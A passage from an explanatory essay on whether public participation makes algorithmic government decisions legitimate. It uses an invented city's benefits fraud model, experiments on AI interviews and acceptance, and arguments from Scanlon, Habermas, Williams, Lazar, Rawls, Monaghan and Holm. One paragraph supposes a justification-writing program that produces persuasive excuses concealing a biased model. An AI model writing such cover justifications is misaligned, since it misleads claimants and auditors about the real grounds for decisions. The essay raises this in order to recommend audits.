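The invented city could borrow the idea by giving its panel a program with a slider for the threshold. As claimants moved the slider, they would see how many people the model would flag and how many of those would be blameless. They might choose the setting that officials had recommended and still trust it more than before. But each group in the laboratory was dividing goods among its own members, while the panel would be choosing for thousands of people who had not used the slider.

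### An AI interview and a lost vote

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. About half had first done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, work and views on employment policy.

A week later, everyone voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, about half the participants saw a chart of other people's views. Each figure on the chart represented someone who had given an interview, and a language model placed the figures according to how strongly it expected each person to support the proposal. Its predictions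 matched people's own votes, for or against, 82 percent of the time. These participants had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high support, and could hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

Finally, participants saw whether the proposal had passed, and the result always went against their vote. In this 2×2 design, 42 people had the interview and saw the chart, 48 had only the interview, 44 saw only the chart, and 47 had neither.

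Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁·AI + β₂·Viz + β₃·(AI × Viz) + controls

Y is a person's score on a measure such as trust. AI is 1 if the person had the interview, Viz is 1 if the person saw the chart, and each is 0 otherwise. The controls include age, income and political orientation. β₁ is the effect of the interview on people who didn't see the chart, and β₂ is the effect of the chart on people who didn't have the interview. β₃ is how much the effect of one changes when people also get the other.

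The table gives β₁ and β₂ in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | AI interview | Seeing others' views |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.76) | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) |
| Trust | No significant effect | 0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) |
| Understanding how the decision came about | No significant effect | 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07) |
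| Willingness to comply | No significant effect | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.51 moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 70 percent of it. The interview made people feel considerably more heard, but it produced no detectable gain in trust or willingness to comply. Measuring only whether people felt heard would have made the interview look very successful.

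The experiment found no clear effect of the interview on trust, but it could easily have missed a modest gain. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the estimates are uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The chart's effect on willingness to comply is also less certain than it looks, because the more usual 95 percent interval would range from just below zero to about 0.7. The researchers measured more than a dozen outcomes, so one or two of the weaker results may well be due to chance. The chart's effects on trust and understanding are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

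The chart had a much smaller effect on people who had given an interview. For trust, β₃ was −0.53, so seeing others' views raised trust by 0.71 among people without an interview but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those with one. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they took the defeat harder. This resembles Folger's frustration effect. If their explanation is right, a city that interviews claimants at length and then shows them why they lost may gain less trust than if it had skipped the interviews.

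Another explanation is possible because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the interview. They invited the interviewees back for the vote and recruited new people for the other two groups. Everyone in the interview groups had therefore agreed to a long conversation, allowed other participants to hear the recording and returned a week later. Such people may be more talkative or more interested in politics, or may expect more from a process that has taken so much of their time. The new recruits met the same formal requirements, and the controls remove some differences between the groups, but not those that nobody measured. This weakens the evidence about the interview more than the evidence about the chart, because the researchers could compare people with and without the chart among both the interviewees and the new recruits.

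The decisions were also simulated. Nobody's wages changed, and participants answered the questions shortly after seeing the results. In a real workflow, a claimant who argues about the threshold and loses may get a visit from an investigator a month later. Participants also had no real decision to comply with, so their stated willingness to comply is weak evidence of what people would actually do.

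The researchers arranged the opinions on the chart to match the outcome. Participants who supported the $30 minimum wage saw a selection of people who mostly opposed it, and those who opposed it saw the reverse. This let the researchers give everyone a believable defeat. But participants therefore trusted the decision more after seeing a majority that the researchers had put together. They also reported understanding better how the decision came about, although the researchers had fixed the outcome in advance. In a later interview, one participant recalled suspecting that the percentages "were not real" until hearing a recording of their own voice. A dishonest agency might be able to raise trust in the same way.

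People who didn't see the chart learned almost nothing about why they had lost, so it isn't clear whether the chart's voices, its personal stories or just its numbers helped. One participant who had neither treatment told the researchers that a percentage would have made the result more believable. If so, a city could get part of the benefit by publishing a vote count. But another participant, who had seen the chart, complained that majority support was "not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business.

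Participants had no influence on the result, which was fixed before they voted. All of them could vote and explain their vote in writing, even those who weren't interviewed, so the experiment measured the effect of giving people more voice rather than the effect of giving them any voice at all.

### Reasons, transparency and human involvement

Seeing other people's views is closer to transparency than to participation, and transparency might improve acceptance even if nobody takes part. Better reasons or a larger role for human officials might also improve it. Several experiments test these alternatives.

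The reasons behind a decision can matter even to people who benefit from it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Martin and Waldman (2022) in which people rejected algorithmic decisions made on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, whether the outcome was good or bad. When the grounds were acceptable, people considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate than those with bad ones. This qualifies Arnesen's result, since a good outcome did not make up for bad reasons. If the invented city's model scored people by the first letter of their surname, a claimant whose surname scored well might well still object. Fixing such a fault could do more for acceptance than holding another round of meetings, though the city might discover the fault through those meetings.

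The source of the data may also matter. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a finding by Waldman and Martin that people consider decisions based on general data from the internet less legitimate than decisions based on data collected for the purpose.

Results on explanations are mixed. In Lee's laboratory, explaining the rules did not help. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) reports that explanations made people feel better informed, and that a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Feeling informed and seeing the procedure as fair both contributed to people's overall judgment. The experiment produced no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

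*Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes experiments in Finland on automated decisions in child protection, with 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both transparency and human discretion made the decisions seem more legitimate. This could be consistent with the result on oversight, because an official with discretion can decide a case differently from the system, while one who oversees it may only watch. People may also care more about human judgment when a decision concerns a child.

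The effects were larger among the administrators than among the citizens. An official who finds a safeguard reassuring may therefore overestimate how much it will reassure the public. If the invented city uses its own staff to test its letter about human review, it should expect the letter to reassure claimants less.

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) examines how much of a decision people are willing to leave to AI. Each of the 572 respondents read about one of three ways of dividing up the European Union's budget: politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or politicians chose from the AI's suggestions. Respondents rated whether people like them could influence the decision, whether the process was fair and whether they accepted the result.

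Respondents gave politicians without AI only 1.9 out of 5 for letting people like them have an influence. The combination of AI and politicians scored about a quarter of a point lower, and AI alone about half a point lower. None of the three arrangements gave citizens a new way to take part, but people apparently felt they had less say when elected politicians gave up some of their own. Ratings of fairness and acceptance did not differ significantly between politicians who used AI and politicians who didn't, but they were clearly lower for AI alone. The respondents were volunteers from a research panel and well educated on average, so the exact figures may not hold for the general public.

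The researchers' later experiment with Roth does include participation. In the summer of 2022, Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 people in Germany to judge a procedure for choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council picked suitable areas. In the other, an AI system proposed them, using data that included local people's acceptance of wind power. A regulatory authority made the final decision in both.

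Respondents rated the version with the citizens' council 0.23 points higher, on a five-point scale, for letting people like them influence the process. Their ratings of fairness, of whether the procedure would achieve its goals and of how acceptable the decision was did not differ significantly. The 95 percent interval for the difference in fairness runs from −0.09 to 0.11 points, so any real difference is unlikely to be much more than a tenth of a point. Some respondents also read a quotation from a government minister who described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict, but this didn't make them more willing to accept AI.

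One version had a council and the other had the AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either. Perhaps neither affects how fair people think the process is. Or perhaps each made the process seem fairer, the AI because it appeared objective, and the two effects cancelled out. Adding a version in which a council uses the AI's proposals and another with neither would distinguish these possibilities. The difference between the versions may also have been too small for respondents to notice. They rated the role of interest groups, including residents, at about 3.9 out of 5 with the council and 3.6 without it.

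People's existing attitudes to wind power were much more closely related to their answers. Respondents whose attitude was one point more favourable rated the decision 0.88 points more acceptable, after the researchers controlled for other factors such as trust in politicians and in AI. This is only a correlation, because attitudes were not randomly assigned, but it fits the finding that people accept decisions they like.

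### What the experiments leave untested

Although all these researchers measured perceived legitimacy or something close to it, only some of them varied participation.

| Research | What the researchers varied | Did participation vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | Speaking before a decision, after it or never | Yes |
| Arnesen | Influence on the decision and who got their way | Yes |
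| Kim and colleagues | Whether a local government held citizen forums | Yes, but only other people's |
| Lee and colleagues | Explanations and control over an allocation | Yes |
| Fulay and colleagues | An AI interview and a view of others' opinions | Yes, through the interview |
| Martin and Waldman | The grounds for a decision and its outcome | No |
| *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* | Explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest | Only as a challenge to a decision |
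| *Algorithmic governance* | Transparency and human discretion | No |
| Starke and Lünich | How much AI decides | No |
| Lünich and colleagues | A citizens' council or an AI system | Yes, but together with AI |

None of these studies gave randomly chosen people a say in designing a public AI workflow that then made decisions about them. Lee's study is probably the closest, but its participants controlled what an algorithm gave them and did not design it. We can reasonably expect that participation will often make people feel heard, but how much it would make benefit claimants trust a fraud model, or accept an investigation, is still a guess.

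The invented city could learn more by randomly choosing whom to invite to its panel and later comparing them with claimants it didn't invite. All 10,000 would still be subject to the same fraud threshold, whether or not they helped choose it, because the city can't give each claimant a separate model. Forty people are far too few for a precise comparison, and if the city thinks it owes every claimant a hearing, it shouldn't withhold one for research. It could still hear everyone in a random order and compare survey answers from those already heard with answers from those still waiting.

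The city could vary what it tells claimants outside the panel. Suppose the panel asked for the high threshold and the city chose the low one. The city first asks all claimants which threshold they prefer, then sends them letters announcing its decision. Half the letters, chosen at random, mention that claimants took part in the discussions. Both versions are true, and any difference between the two groups' answers would show the effect of knowing that other claimants took part.

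If 40 percent of the claimants reply to both surveys and 70 percent of those wanted the high threshold, the city will have 2,800 losers, or 1,400 for each letter. That gives the city a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points. An independent organisation should collect the answers, since claimants may not tell the benefits office what they think of it.

The city should ask again a few months later, when some claimants have been through an investigation. It can also look at what people do, as Greenberg did when he measured theft, but behaviour can be hard to interpret. Appeals might fall because claimants accept the decisions or because they have given up, and might rise because claimants are angrier or because they have started to believe an appeal could succeed.

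A third letter would make the test more demanding by also telling claimants that the panel had asked for the high threshold, that the city had refused, and why. Claimants might respect the candour, or they might be angrier than if they had never heard of the panel. If this letter gets a worse response than the one that only mentions claimants' participation, some of the acceptance of the shorter letter depended on omitting this information.

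## Testing whether that acceptance is justified

Suppose the invented city compares its letters and finds that claimants are happiest with the one that mentions their panel but leaves out what the panel wanted. The city would then know which letter claimants prefer, but not whether it has a right to score anyone. To find that out, it has to ask why claimants accept the model and whether people who knew how it worked would have good reason to accept it.

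### Why acceptance can mislead

People get used to things. Stone and Mittelstadt call this "embeddedness" and note that it also leads people to overlook misconduct. A claimant whose first risk score shocked her may barely notice her fifth. Approval could therefore rise every year even if the model doesn't improve.

Dependence can have a similar effect. Someone who needs her payment to buy food may find it easier to believe that the benefits office treats her properly than that her income depends on people with no right to control it.

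Claimants also can't blame anyone for an error rate that the vendor has never shown them. And people may approve of judgments from a computer that they would resent from an official, because the computer seems objective. Merely using large amounts of data can strengthen that impression. A claimant might be furious with a caseworker who thought she looked dishonest, yet accept the same judgment from a program trained on that caseworker's old files.

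None of this shows that acceptance is mistaken, since people get used to good systems too. But if 80 percent of claimants would approve of the model whether or not caseworkers were careful, their approval is no evidence that caseworkers are careful.

### The case for taking acceptance seriously

Abiri takes a sociological view of legitimacy, equating it with public recognition. In his view, people recognise a power as rightful when it appears to follow rules, when they can understand the reasons for its decisions, and when it belongs to institutions that represent them. His main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people speak and organise, but the public still began to ask why a handful of companies should decide who gets heard, and the companies risked losing users and facing stricter regulation. Meta responded by setting up the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews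 its decisions about posts. Abiri thinks such procedures can make Meta's moderation less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power over public debate.

A lack of recognition causes practical problems. If claimants see the fraud model as an imposition, they may tell officials as little as possible, which would give the model worse data and the city more cases to investigate. Stone and Mittelstadt also allow that beliefs about legitimacy often reflect an institution's real merits, so acceptance can be a rough guide to those merits. Activists have also used public disapproval effectively, as in the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

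A claimant who calls the model legitimate has some standard in mind, such as careful review, and we can check whether the model meets it.

### Two versions of the city

Imagine two versions of the city, one deceptive and one candid. Both use the low threshold, so both flag 960 blameless claimants.

In the deceptive city, officials promise a careful review of every flag, but caseworkers approve each one within seconds, and payments stop the same day. In a survey, 80 percent of claimants approve of the system.

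The candid city publishes how its model works and how long caseworkers spend on each file. It keeps paying people while it investigates them, and an independent reviewer can correct mistakes. The elected council heard a panel of claimants argue for the high threshold, then chose the low one and published its reasons. 70 percent of claimants still object.

If approval settled the matter, the deceptive city would be the more legitimate of the two.

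### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This test does not depend on what people actually approve of. Scanlon was writing about morality in general, but one can also ask whether anyone living under a particular rule could reasonably reject it.

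Anyone can find something to dislike in any rule, so whether an objection is reasonable depends on how it compares with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* stresses that the basic issue is the grounds individuals have for accepting or rejecting a principle, not the value of outcomes. On the usual reading, this means comparing complaints person by person instead of adding them up.

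The deceptive city clearly fails this test. *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism* (Cohen, 2015) gives lying as one example of an act that is wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit it. Officials may like having fewer complaints, but that is a poor reason for claimants to accept a rule that lets officials claim safeguards that don't exist. Claimants' approval in the survey doesn't help the city, because it was not informed.

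The candid city is harder to judge. The low threshold saves $450,000 a year, or 90 cents per adult, but puts 710 more blameless claimants under investigation. If each investigation does $200 worth of harm, the added harm is $142,000, which is less than the city saves. But blameless claimants have a stronger individual complaint than taxpayers do. No taxpayer loses more than 90 cents under the high threshold, while a blameless claimant who is investigated under the low one loses $200. Philosophers disagree about whether her complaint should reflect that loss or only the risk of it, but even the added risk amounts to an expected loss of about $15 for each blameless claimant. It seems that a blameless claimant could reasonably reject the low threshold.

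That conclusion changes if the city has a fixed budget for benefits, so that fraud leaves less for other applicants. The $450,000 could then pay 90 more people $5,000 each. Someone who gets nothing because the money ran out has a much stronger complaint than someone who is investigated needlessly, so the claimants' objection to the low threshold no longer looks decisive. The relevant evidence therefore includes the city's budget rules as well as testimony about how investigations affect people.

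Anyone, including the officials who want the model, can make this comparison without holding a meeting. Those officials may underestimate burdens they have never experienced. The comparison also leaves out who is entitled to choose the threshold.

### Agreement in free discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. He wanted people to hold that discussion themselves. People often misjudge others' interests, and a real discussion lets those others correct them. The discussion must be open to everyone affected. Participants must be able to question any claim without fear, and only the quality of the arguments should persuade them.

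A record of the candid city's hearing would provide some of the evidence by showing who came, who spoke, what information they had, and whether the council could still change its mind. Participants are the best judges of whether they felt free to speak, though an independent organisation should ask them. The deceptive city has no comparable evidence, because its claimants answered a survey without knowing the facts or hearing one another.

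The candid city's discussion was much better, but it ended in disagreement. If a threshold is valid only when everyone could agree to it, perhaps no threshold is valid, because many taxpayers would object to the high one and claimants object to the low one. Refusing to choose a threshold isn't neutral either, because doing nothing about fraud also affects people.

Habermas allowed for this in *Between Facts and Norms*, his main work on law and democracy. People who can't agree on a policy may still agree on fair terms for bargaining or on a majority vote, as long as the losers can reopen the question later. The candid city might meet this standard if the council promised to reconsider the threshold after a year. Claimants could fairly reply that reopening the question would do little to help a permanent minority of 2 percent. It would help more if the council had to respond to new evidence,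 for instance by justifying the threshold again if investigations did more harm than it had expected.

Even a well-run discussion can favour people who speak confidently. It also has to stop at some point, and claimants' children can't take part.

### Acceptance that power produces

The British philosopher Bernard Williams was suspicious of political theories that begin with a moral ideal and then apply it to politics. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) begins with the need for order and safety. A state that provides order by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. If it also tells them that they would be wrong to resist, it owes each of them a justification, and being stronger does not count as one.

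But people can accept a bad justification if the state has drilled it into them. Williams therefore adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, under which acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) interprets this as a ban on circular reasoning. If citizens trust their rulers only because the rulers' schools taught them to, their trust is not independent evidence that the rulers deserve it.

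Williams admits that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief. Nearly everything people believe about a government owes something to that government, which runs schools and publishes statistics. The deceptive city lied to claimants rather than threatening them, but the same office controls their income and most of what they can learn about its work, which is a reason to think that coercion produced their approval. Williams put the point more broadly in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*. As Aytac quotes him, people who discover that they accept a moral claim only because of somebody's power have no reason to go on accepting it.

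An independent researcher could test this by telling a random half of the claimants how long caseworkers really spend on each flag, then asking everyone whether they approve. If approval is 80 percent among those who still believe the official story and 30 percent among those who know the truth, most of the approval depended on the lie. Such an effect is plausible, since in the 2026 experiment on lost votes, a chart that researchers had arranged raised people's trust. If approval stays at 80 percent, the lie was not responsible for it, but habit or fear might be.

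Failing this test shows only that the approval is worthless as evidence, since a city could lie about a model that it could have justified honestly. The test is also of little use in the candid city, where most claimants don't approve and there is little acceptance to discount. Williams notes that anyone who feels aggrieved can demand a justification, so the claimants' objections alone don't prove that there is a genuine case to answer. The candid city does owe claimants a justification, because it threatens them with penalties and expects them to obey, and it has at least offered one.

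Aytac argues that Williams's principle discounts too much. He cites research on social identity suggesting that people may accept a state's claims because of how it treats somebody else. A taxpayer in the invented city might approve of scoring claimants because it makes him feel part of the honest majority. The city's power helped to produce his approval, but the city isn't coercing or dominating him. Aytac concludes that a principle meant to detect domination should ignore such cases. That seems right for judging whether the city dominates the taxpayer, but we should still discount his approval as a reason to keep the model, because his pride isn't evidence that the model is justified.

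### Reasons that the public can check

A further requirement is publicity. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that when the stakes are high, the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He compares authorising officials to act in secret to consenting to something without knowing what it is.

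Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret program to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't prove that she's a constable, and nobody else can vouch for her. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority but failed. He similarly argues that people who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals don't yet have an equal relationship with those officials.

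On his account, officials owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, not only to the people they decide about. They have to give a reasonably competent citizen enough information to judge the system, but they don't have to explain every line of code, and they have to explain individual decisions only when someone asks. The citizen should be able to learn what rules and data the system uses, whether similar people get similar results, and whether a trivial change in someone's file would reverse the result. She should also be able to trace each important choice to a person with authority to make it.

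Robodebt shows why the rules matter. This automated Australian system sent debt notices to people who had received benefits, and it calculated the debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost her job, the system would treat her as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed and entitled to benefits. As Lazar notes, a class action revealed that the government had no legal basis for raising debts this way. A citizen who knew the rule could have seen the mistake without understanding any software.

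The deceptive city fails the publicity test because nobody outside the office can discover how little time caseworkers spend on each flag. An auditor would need the computer logs, not just an official description of the procedure. The candid city passes, but so could a city that published a cruel rule. Some philosophers reject publicity as a condition of legitimacy because they think a government might have the right to rule even if ordinary observers couldn't tell. Even if they are correct, a city that can't show how it makes decisions gives claimants no good reason to believe it has that right.

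A general explanation may satisfy voters but be useless to the woman whose payments have stopped. Abiri, drawing on democratic theory, adds that officials must connect each outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way the affected person can follow. This is difficult when the only reason is statistical. Her resemblance to people who committed fraud may justify looking at her file, but stopping her payments requires some fact about her, such as wages she didn't declare.

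### Reasons why a decision is correct

Some philosophers would go further and replace transparency about algorithms with what they call justifiability. Transparency shows how a program reached its result, while a justification gives the reasons that make the decision correct. Suppose the model flags a claimant because she changed address three times. Knowing this, she still can't tell whether the city ought to investigate her. If an official points out that her bank statement shows undeclared wages, she can tell, even if the model never used the statement. She can also respond, perhaps by proving the money was a loan from her sister.

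On this view, a second program could write the justification after the first has made its recommendation, whether or not the first program reasoned that way. The danger is that the second program will write persuasive excuses. Suppose the first program flags people with foreign-sounding names when their declared income is $300 too low, and everyone else only when it is $600 too low. Either limit would be defensible if the city applied it to everyone, so each letter explaining a flag would sound reasonable, and no claimant could see the bias from her own letter.

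Defenders of justifiability accept the danger and recommend regular audits to check that the reasons are consistent from case to case. In this example, an auditor would also have to examine claimants whom the model did not flag, since they never receive a letter. Such audits could catch many problems, but they would also have to establish whether caseworkers considered the justifications at all. In the deceptive city, a program could write an excellent justification for every flag, and caseworkers would still approve each flag within seconds.

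Justifications of this kind work best when people agree on what would make a decision correct. Officials and claimants can agree that undeclared wages are a reason to investigate, but they disagree about how many innocent people the city may investigate to catch one more person who is cheating. If a program presented one threshold as correct, that threshold would only reflect one side's view.

### A way to challenge the decision

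Reasons are of limited use to people who can't act on them. Lazar treats contestability as one of the conditions for using power legitimately, and it is one of Abiri's three principles for regulating AI. Abiri wants challenges to be easy to bring, reviewers to be impartial, and remedies to correct the rules as well as individual results.

The results of appeals are better evidence than the existence of an appeal form. A claimant needs to know that she can appeal and to get a decision before her rent is due. An auditor could take a random sample of flags, have experienced outsiders investigate them thoroughly, and see whether the appeals process corrects the mistakes they find. In the deceptive city, 960 blameless people receive flags and nobody ever overturns one, so the right of appeal does not protect them.

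The candid city's reviewer corrects mistakes, but she could clear all 960 blameless claimants one at a time without changing the threshold that put them under review. Claimants need a way to challenge the threshold itself, such as a right to make the council reconsider it when the reviewer finds too many errors. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the same model, or she may repeat its mistakes. Even a perfect appeals process puts the work of appealing on claimants, some of whom will be too ill or too frightened to do it.

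### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Deceptive city | Candid city |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval among claimants | Passes | Fails |
| Scanlon: no one could reasonably reject the rule | Fails | Depends on who bears the cost of fraud |
| Habermas: all affected could agree | Fails | Fails on the threshold itself, but may pass on the procedure |
| Williams: power did not produce the acceptance | Fails | Hardly applies, because few claimants accept |
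| Publicity | Fails | Passes |
| Justifiability | May pass on paper | Passes for individual cases, but not for the threshold |
| Contestability | Fails | Passes for individual cases, and for the threshold only if claimants can challenge it |

The deceptive city does well only if we trust the survey or take the city's letters at face value. The tests give different results for the candid city because some concern the content of a rule and others concern how officials make and apply it. If taxpayers bear the cost of fraud, the council may have used a good procedure to choose a threshold that claimants could reasonably reject. A claimant can consistently say that the council was entitled to decide and that it decided wrongly, as people do after elections. She would then have a good reason to campaign for the high threshold, but not necessarily to deny that the council may set one.

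The reverse is possible too. If the deceptive city has a fixed benefits budget, its low threshold may be one that nobody could reasonably reject. But the city would still have lied about its caseworkers and left blameless people without a remedy. An official who knew only that the threshold was defensible might wrongly conclude that the whole workflow was defensible.

### Whether hypothetical agreement replaces real people

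Claimants in the candid city said no, and they might be infuriated when a philosopher tells them that they could have agreed. Hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone the way a promise does. For example, even if you would have sold me your bicycle for $100 last week, I still can't take it and leave the money.

Scanlon doesn't need to claim that hypothetical agreement binds anyone, because he asks what people could reasonably reject in order to find the reasons for and against a principle. Actual agreement alone can't show that a principle is justified, as the deceptive city shows, and requiring it from everyone would give each of the 300 fraudulent claimants a veto. Rawls's public reason also relies on what reasonable people could accept.

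The objection is much more serious when officials use hypothetical agreement as a reason not to ask claimants. An official who imagines what a reasonable claimant would accept may imagine somebody much like himself. Williams's approach leaves less room for this, at least in theory. According to Aytac, Williams starts from the beliefs that disadvantaged people actually have and imagines them critically questioning their own situation. But somebody still has to imagine that questioning, and outsiders who claim to know what people would believe if they reflected properly can be as overbearing as officials.

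Real people also have to choose when several rules survive the tests, as both thresholds might.

In the candid city, 70 percent of claimants object. Only 3 percent of claimants are fraudulent, so a wish to get away with cheating can't explain most of the opposition. The council shouldn't simply defer to the objectors, but it should find out whether they know something that it left out of its reasoning.

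Suppose they explain that some landlords evict tenants who come under investigation. If this happens in one in 20 investigations, and an eviction does $10,000 of harm, the average harm of an investigation rises from $200 to $700. The extra investigations under the low threshold then do $497,000 of harm to blameless claimants, which is more than the $450,000 that the threshold saves. The council might not have learned about these evictions by reflecting on what a reasonable claimant would accept.

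## Finding the faults that participation cannot excuse

Suppose the candid city's council learns about the evictions, switches to the high threshold and wins over most claimants. The model still flags 250 blameless people, 200 of them among the 1,000 claimants who move often. If 3 percent of these movers are committing fraud, the same share as among all claimants, the model flags about 21 percent of blameless movers and only 0.6 percent of other blameless claimants. When the movers complain, the council truthfully answers that it heard a panel, debated the plan in public and took a vote. Whether that answers the complaint depends on how far a good procedure can justify a bad result.

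### How a procedure can justify its results

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to meet it. If everyone should get an equal slice of cake, one person can cut it and take the last piece. She will cut equal slices because the others would otherwise leave her the smallest. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a properly run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. If people bet freely at fair odds and nobody cheats, any amount they end up with is fair.

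Rawls stresses that people must actually carry out a pure procedure for it to justify a result, so a hypothetical vote can't replace a real one.

An AI workflow usually mixes these kinds of justice. Flagging people for fraud resembles a trial, because whether a claimant is committing fraud is a matter of fact. A lottery for places on a panel resembles a fair bet. Choosing a threshold combines the two, because some thresholds are plainly too low, but a fair vote may be the only way to choose among the defensible ones. A city that holds such a vote may wrongly assume that it also settled whether the model flags the right people.

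Trials and models both make mistakes, so defenders of a procedure have to explain why a mistaken result should stand. The usual explanation, which Monaghan (2022) calls the transmission thesis in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, is that a procedure with certain properties passes a normative property to its outputs. In this case the normative property is legitimacy, which Monaghan understands as permission to exercise political power. The philosopher David Estlund illustrates the idea with a jury. A jailer who privately thinks the jury was wrong shouldn't release the prisoner, because an honest mistake doesn't cancel the verdict's authority.

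A bribed judge's verdict has no such authority, so it matters which properties *q* includes. People who say participation makes a workflow legitimate are in effect proposing that *q* includes participation. They may be right, but *q* could also include properties the workflow lacks.

### When the errors fall on one group

Monaghan argues for three such properties. A procedure must be highly reliable, its result must not come from a predictable kind of failure, and its failures must fall fairly evenly across the population. He imagines a legal system that is right 90 percent of the time but whose errors fall mostly on a minority. Members of that minority could fairly ask, "Why should I obey the output of this procedure?" They could also deny that the errors are honest mistakes, even if no official meant them harm.

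Holm argues that accuracy and fairness are enough to make some medical algorithms legitimate, and in 2023 applied this argument to IDx-DR, a device that checks for an eye disease that diabetes can cause and that may lead to blindness if untreated. A doctor photographs the patient's retinas, and the device recommends either a visit to a specialist or another screening in 12 months. Holm supposes that doctors always follow the recommendation and that it is right for 90 of 100 patients. In this example, 80 patients belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority, and all ten errors are missed cases of the disease.

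| Errors on the minority | Errors on the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 93.75% |
| 2 | 8 | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is 90 percent in every row. Because the minority is much smaller, splitting the errors five and five is less fair than it looks. It gives a minority patient a 25 percent risk of an error, four times a majority patient's risk. Equal error rates require two errors on the minority and eight on the majority. When all ten errors fall on the majority, Monaghan's objection seems to apply to that group too, but the device is still right about seven in eight of its members. The majority's complaint is much weaker than the minority's in the first row, which suggests that each person's risk matters more than the group's share of the errors.

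Equal error rates can also mean different things. Suppose 10 of the minority patients and 16 of the majority patients have the disease, and the device misses two of the sick minority patients (20 percent) and eight of the sick majority patients (50 percent). Someone who wants every sick patient to have the same chance of treatment would prefer that it miss about four minority patients and six majority patients.

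A hospital also has to rule out chance. If ten errors fell at random on these 100 patients, five or more would land on the minority about 2.5 percent of the time. A five-five split in one batch is therefore a reason to check more patients before blaming the device. All ten would land on the minority about once in 94 million batches, which is too rare to attribute to chance.

If the 100 patients vote between the first row and the last in their own interests, the majority wins by 80 to 20 and gets a device that never gives its members a wrong result. Everyone took part, had an equal vote and knew the facts, but it is hard to see how the 80 could justify the choice to the 20, half of whom will get a wrong result.

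Rawls's account of majority rule helps to explain why. People accept that majorities will sometimes pass unjust laws, because no workable procedure would always decide in their favour. But they accept this only if the burden of injustice falls more or less evenly on all groups in the long run. Rawls therefore doubts that permanent minorities who have suffered injustice for many years have a duty to comply. The vote would be easier to defend if the two groups took turns bearing the device's errors, but the same group will bear them again next year.

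The first arrangement might still be better than not using the device. If doctors without it would miss 12 of the minority's cases, missing 10 is an improvement, and the hospital may be right to use the device until it finds a better one. Monaghan would call this an argument from consequences, which can justify going along with a bad procedure without making its results legitimate. The hospital should also look for alternatives that weren't on the ballot. It could use the device for the majority and send all 20 minority patients straight to a specialist, which would take at most 20 appointments.

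In the invented city, the movers are in the same position as the minority patients. Restricting the vote to claimants would protect them from the 98 percent of the city's adults who are not claimants, but other claimants would still outnumber them by nine to one.

### Whether accuracy and fairness are enough

Holm concludes that referrals of this kind are legitimate if the procedure is accurate enough and distributes its errors fairly. He calls these properties instrumental because they concern what the procedure achieves. He also considers three requirements that people often add regardless of their effect on results, and argues that none is necessary here.

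Holm argues that forbidding a program to use a characteristic such as race, as many people think we always should, can make the program worse for the people the rule is supposed to protect. He quotes Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things but hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore a much stronger sign of danger in a white man than in a Black man, but a program that ignored race would treat the two men as equally dangerous.

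Others want a single threshold for everyone. Holm imagines Paula and Paul, who belong to different groups and have the same risk score. A hospital refers only Paula because it uses different thresholds to even out the groups' error rates. Holm admits that Paul's complaint raises a very difficult question, but he answers that referrals distribute scarce appointments across a whole population, so the hospital can tell Paul that "the decision is not really about you".

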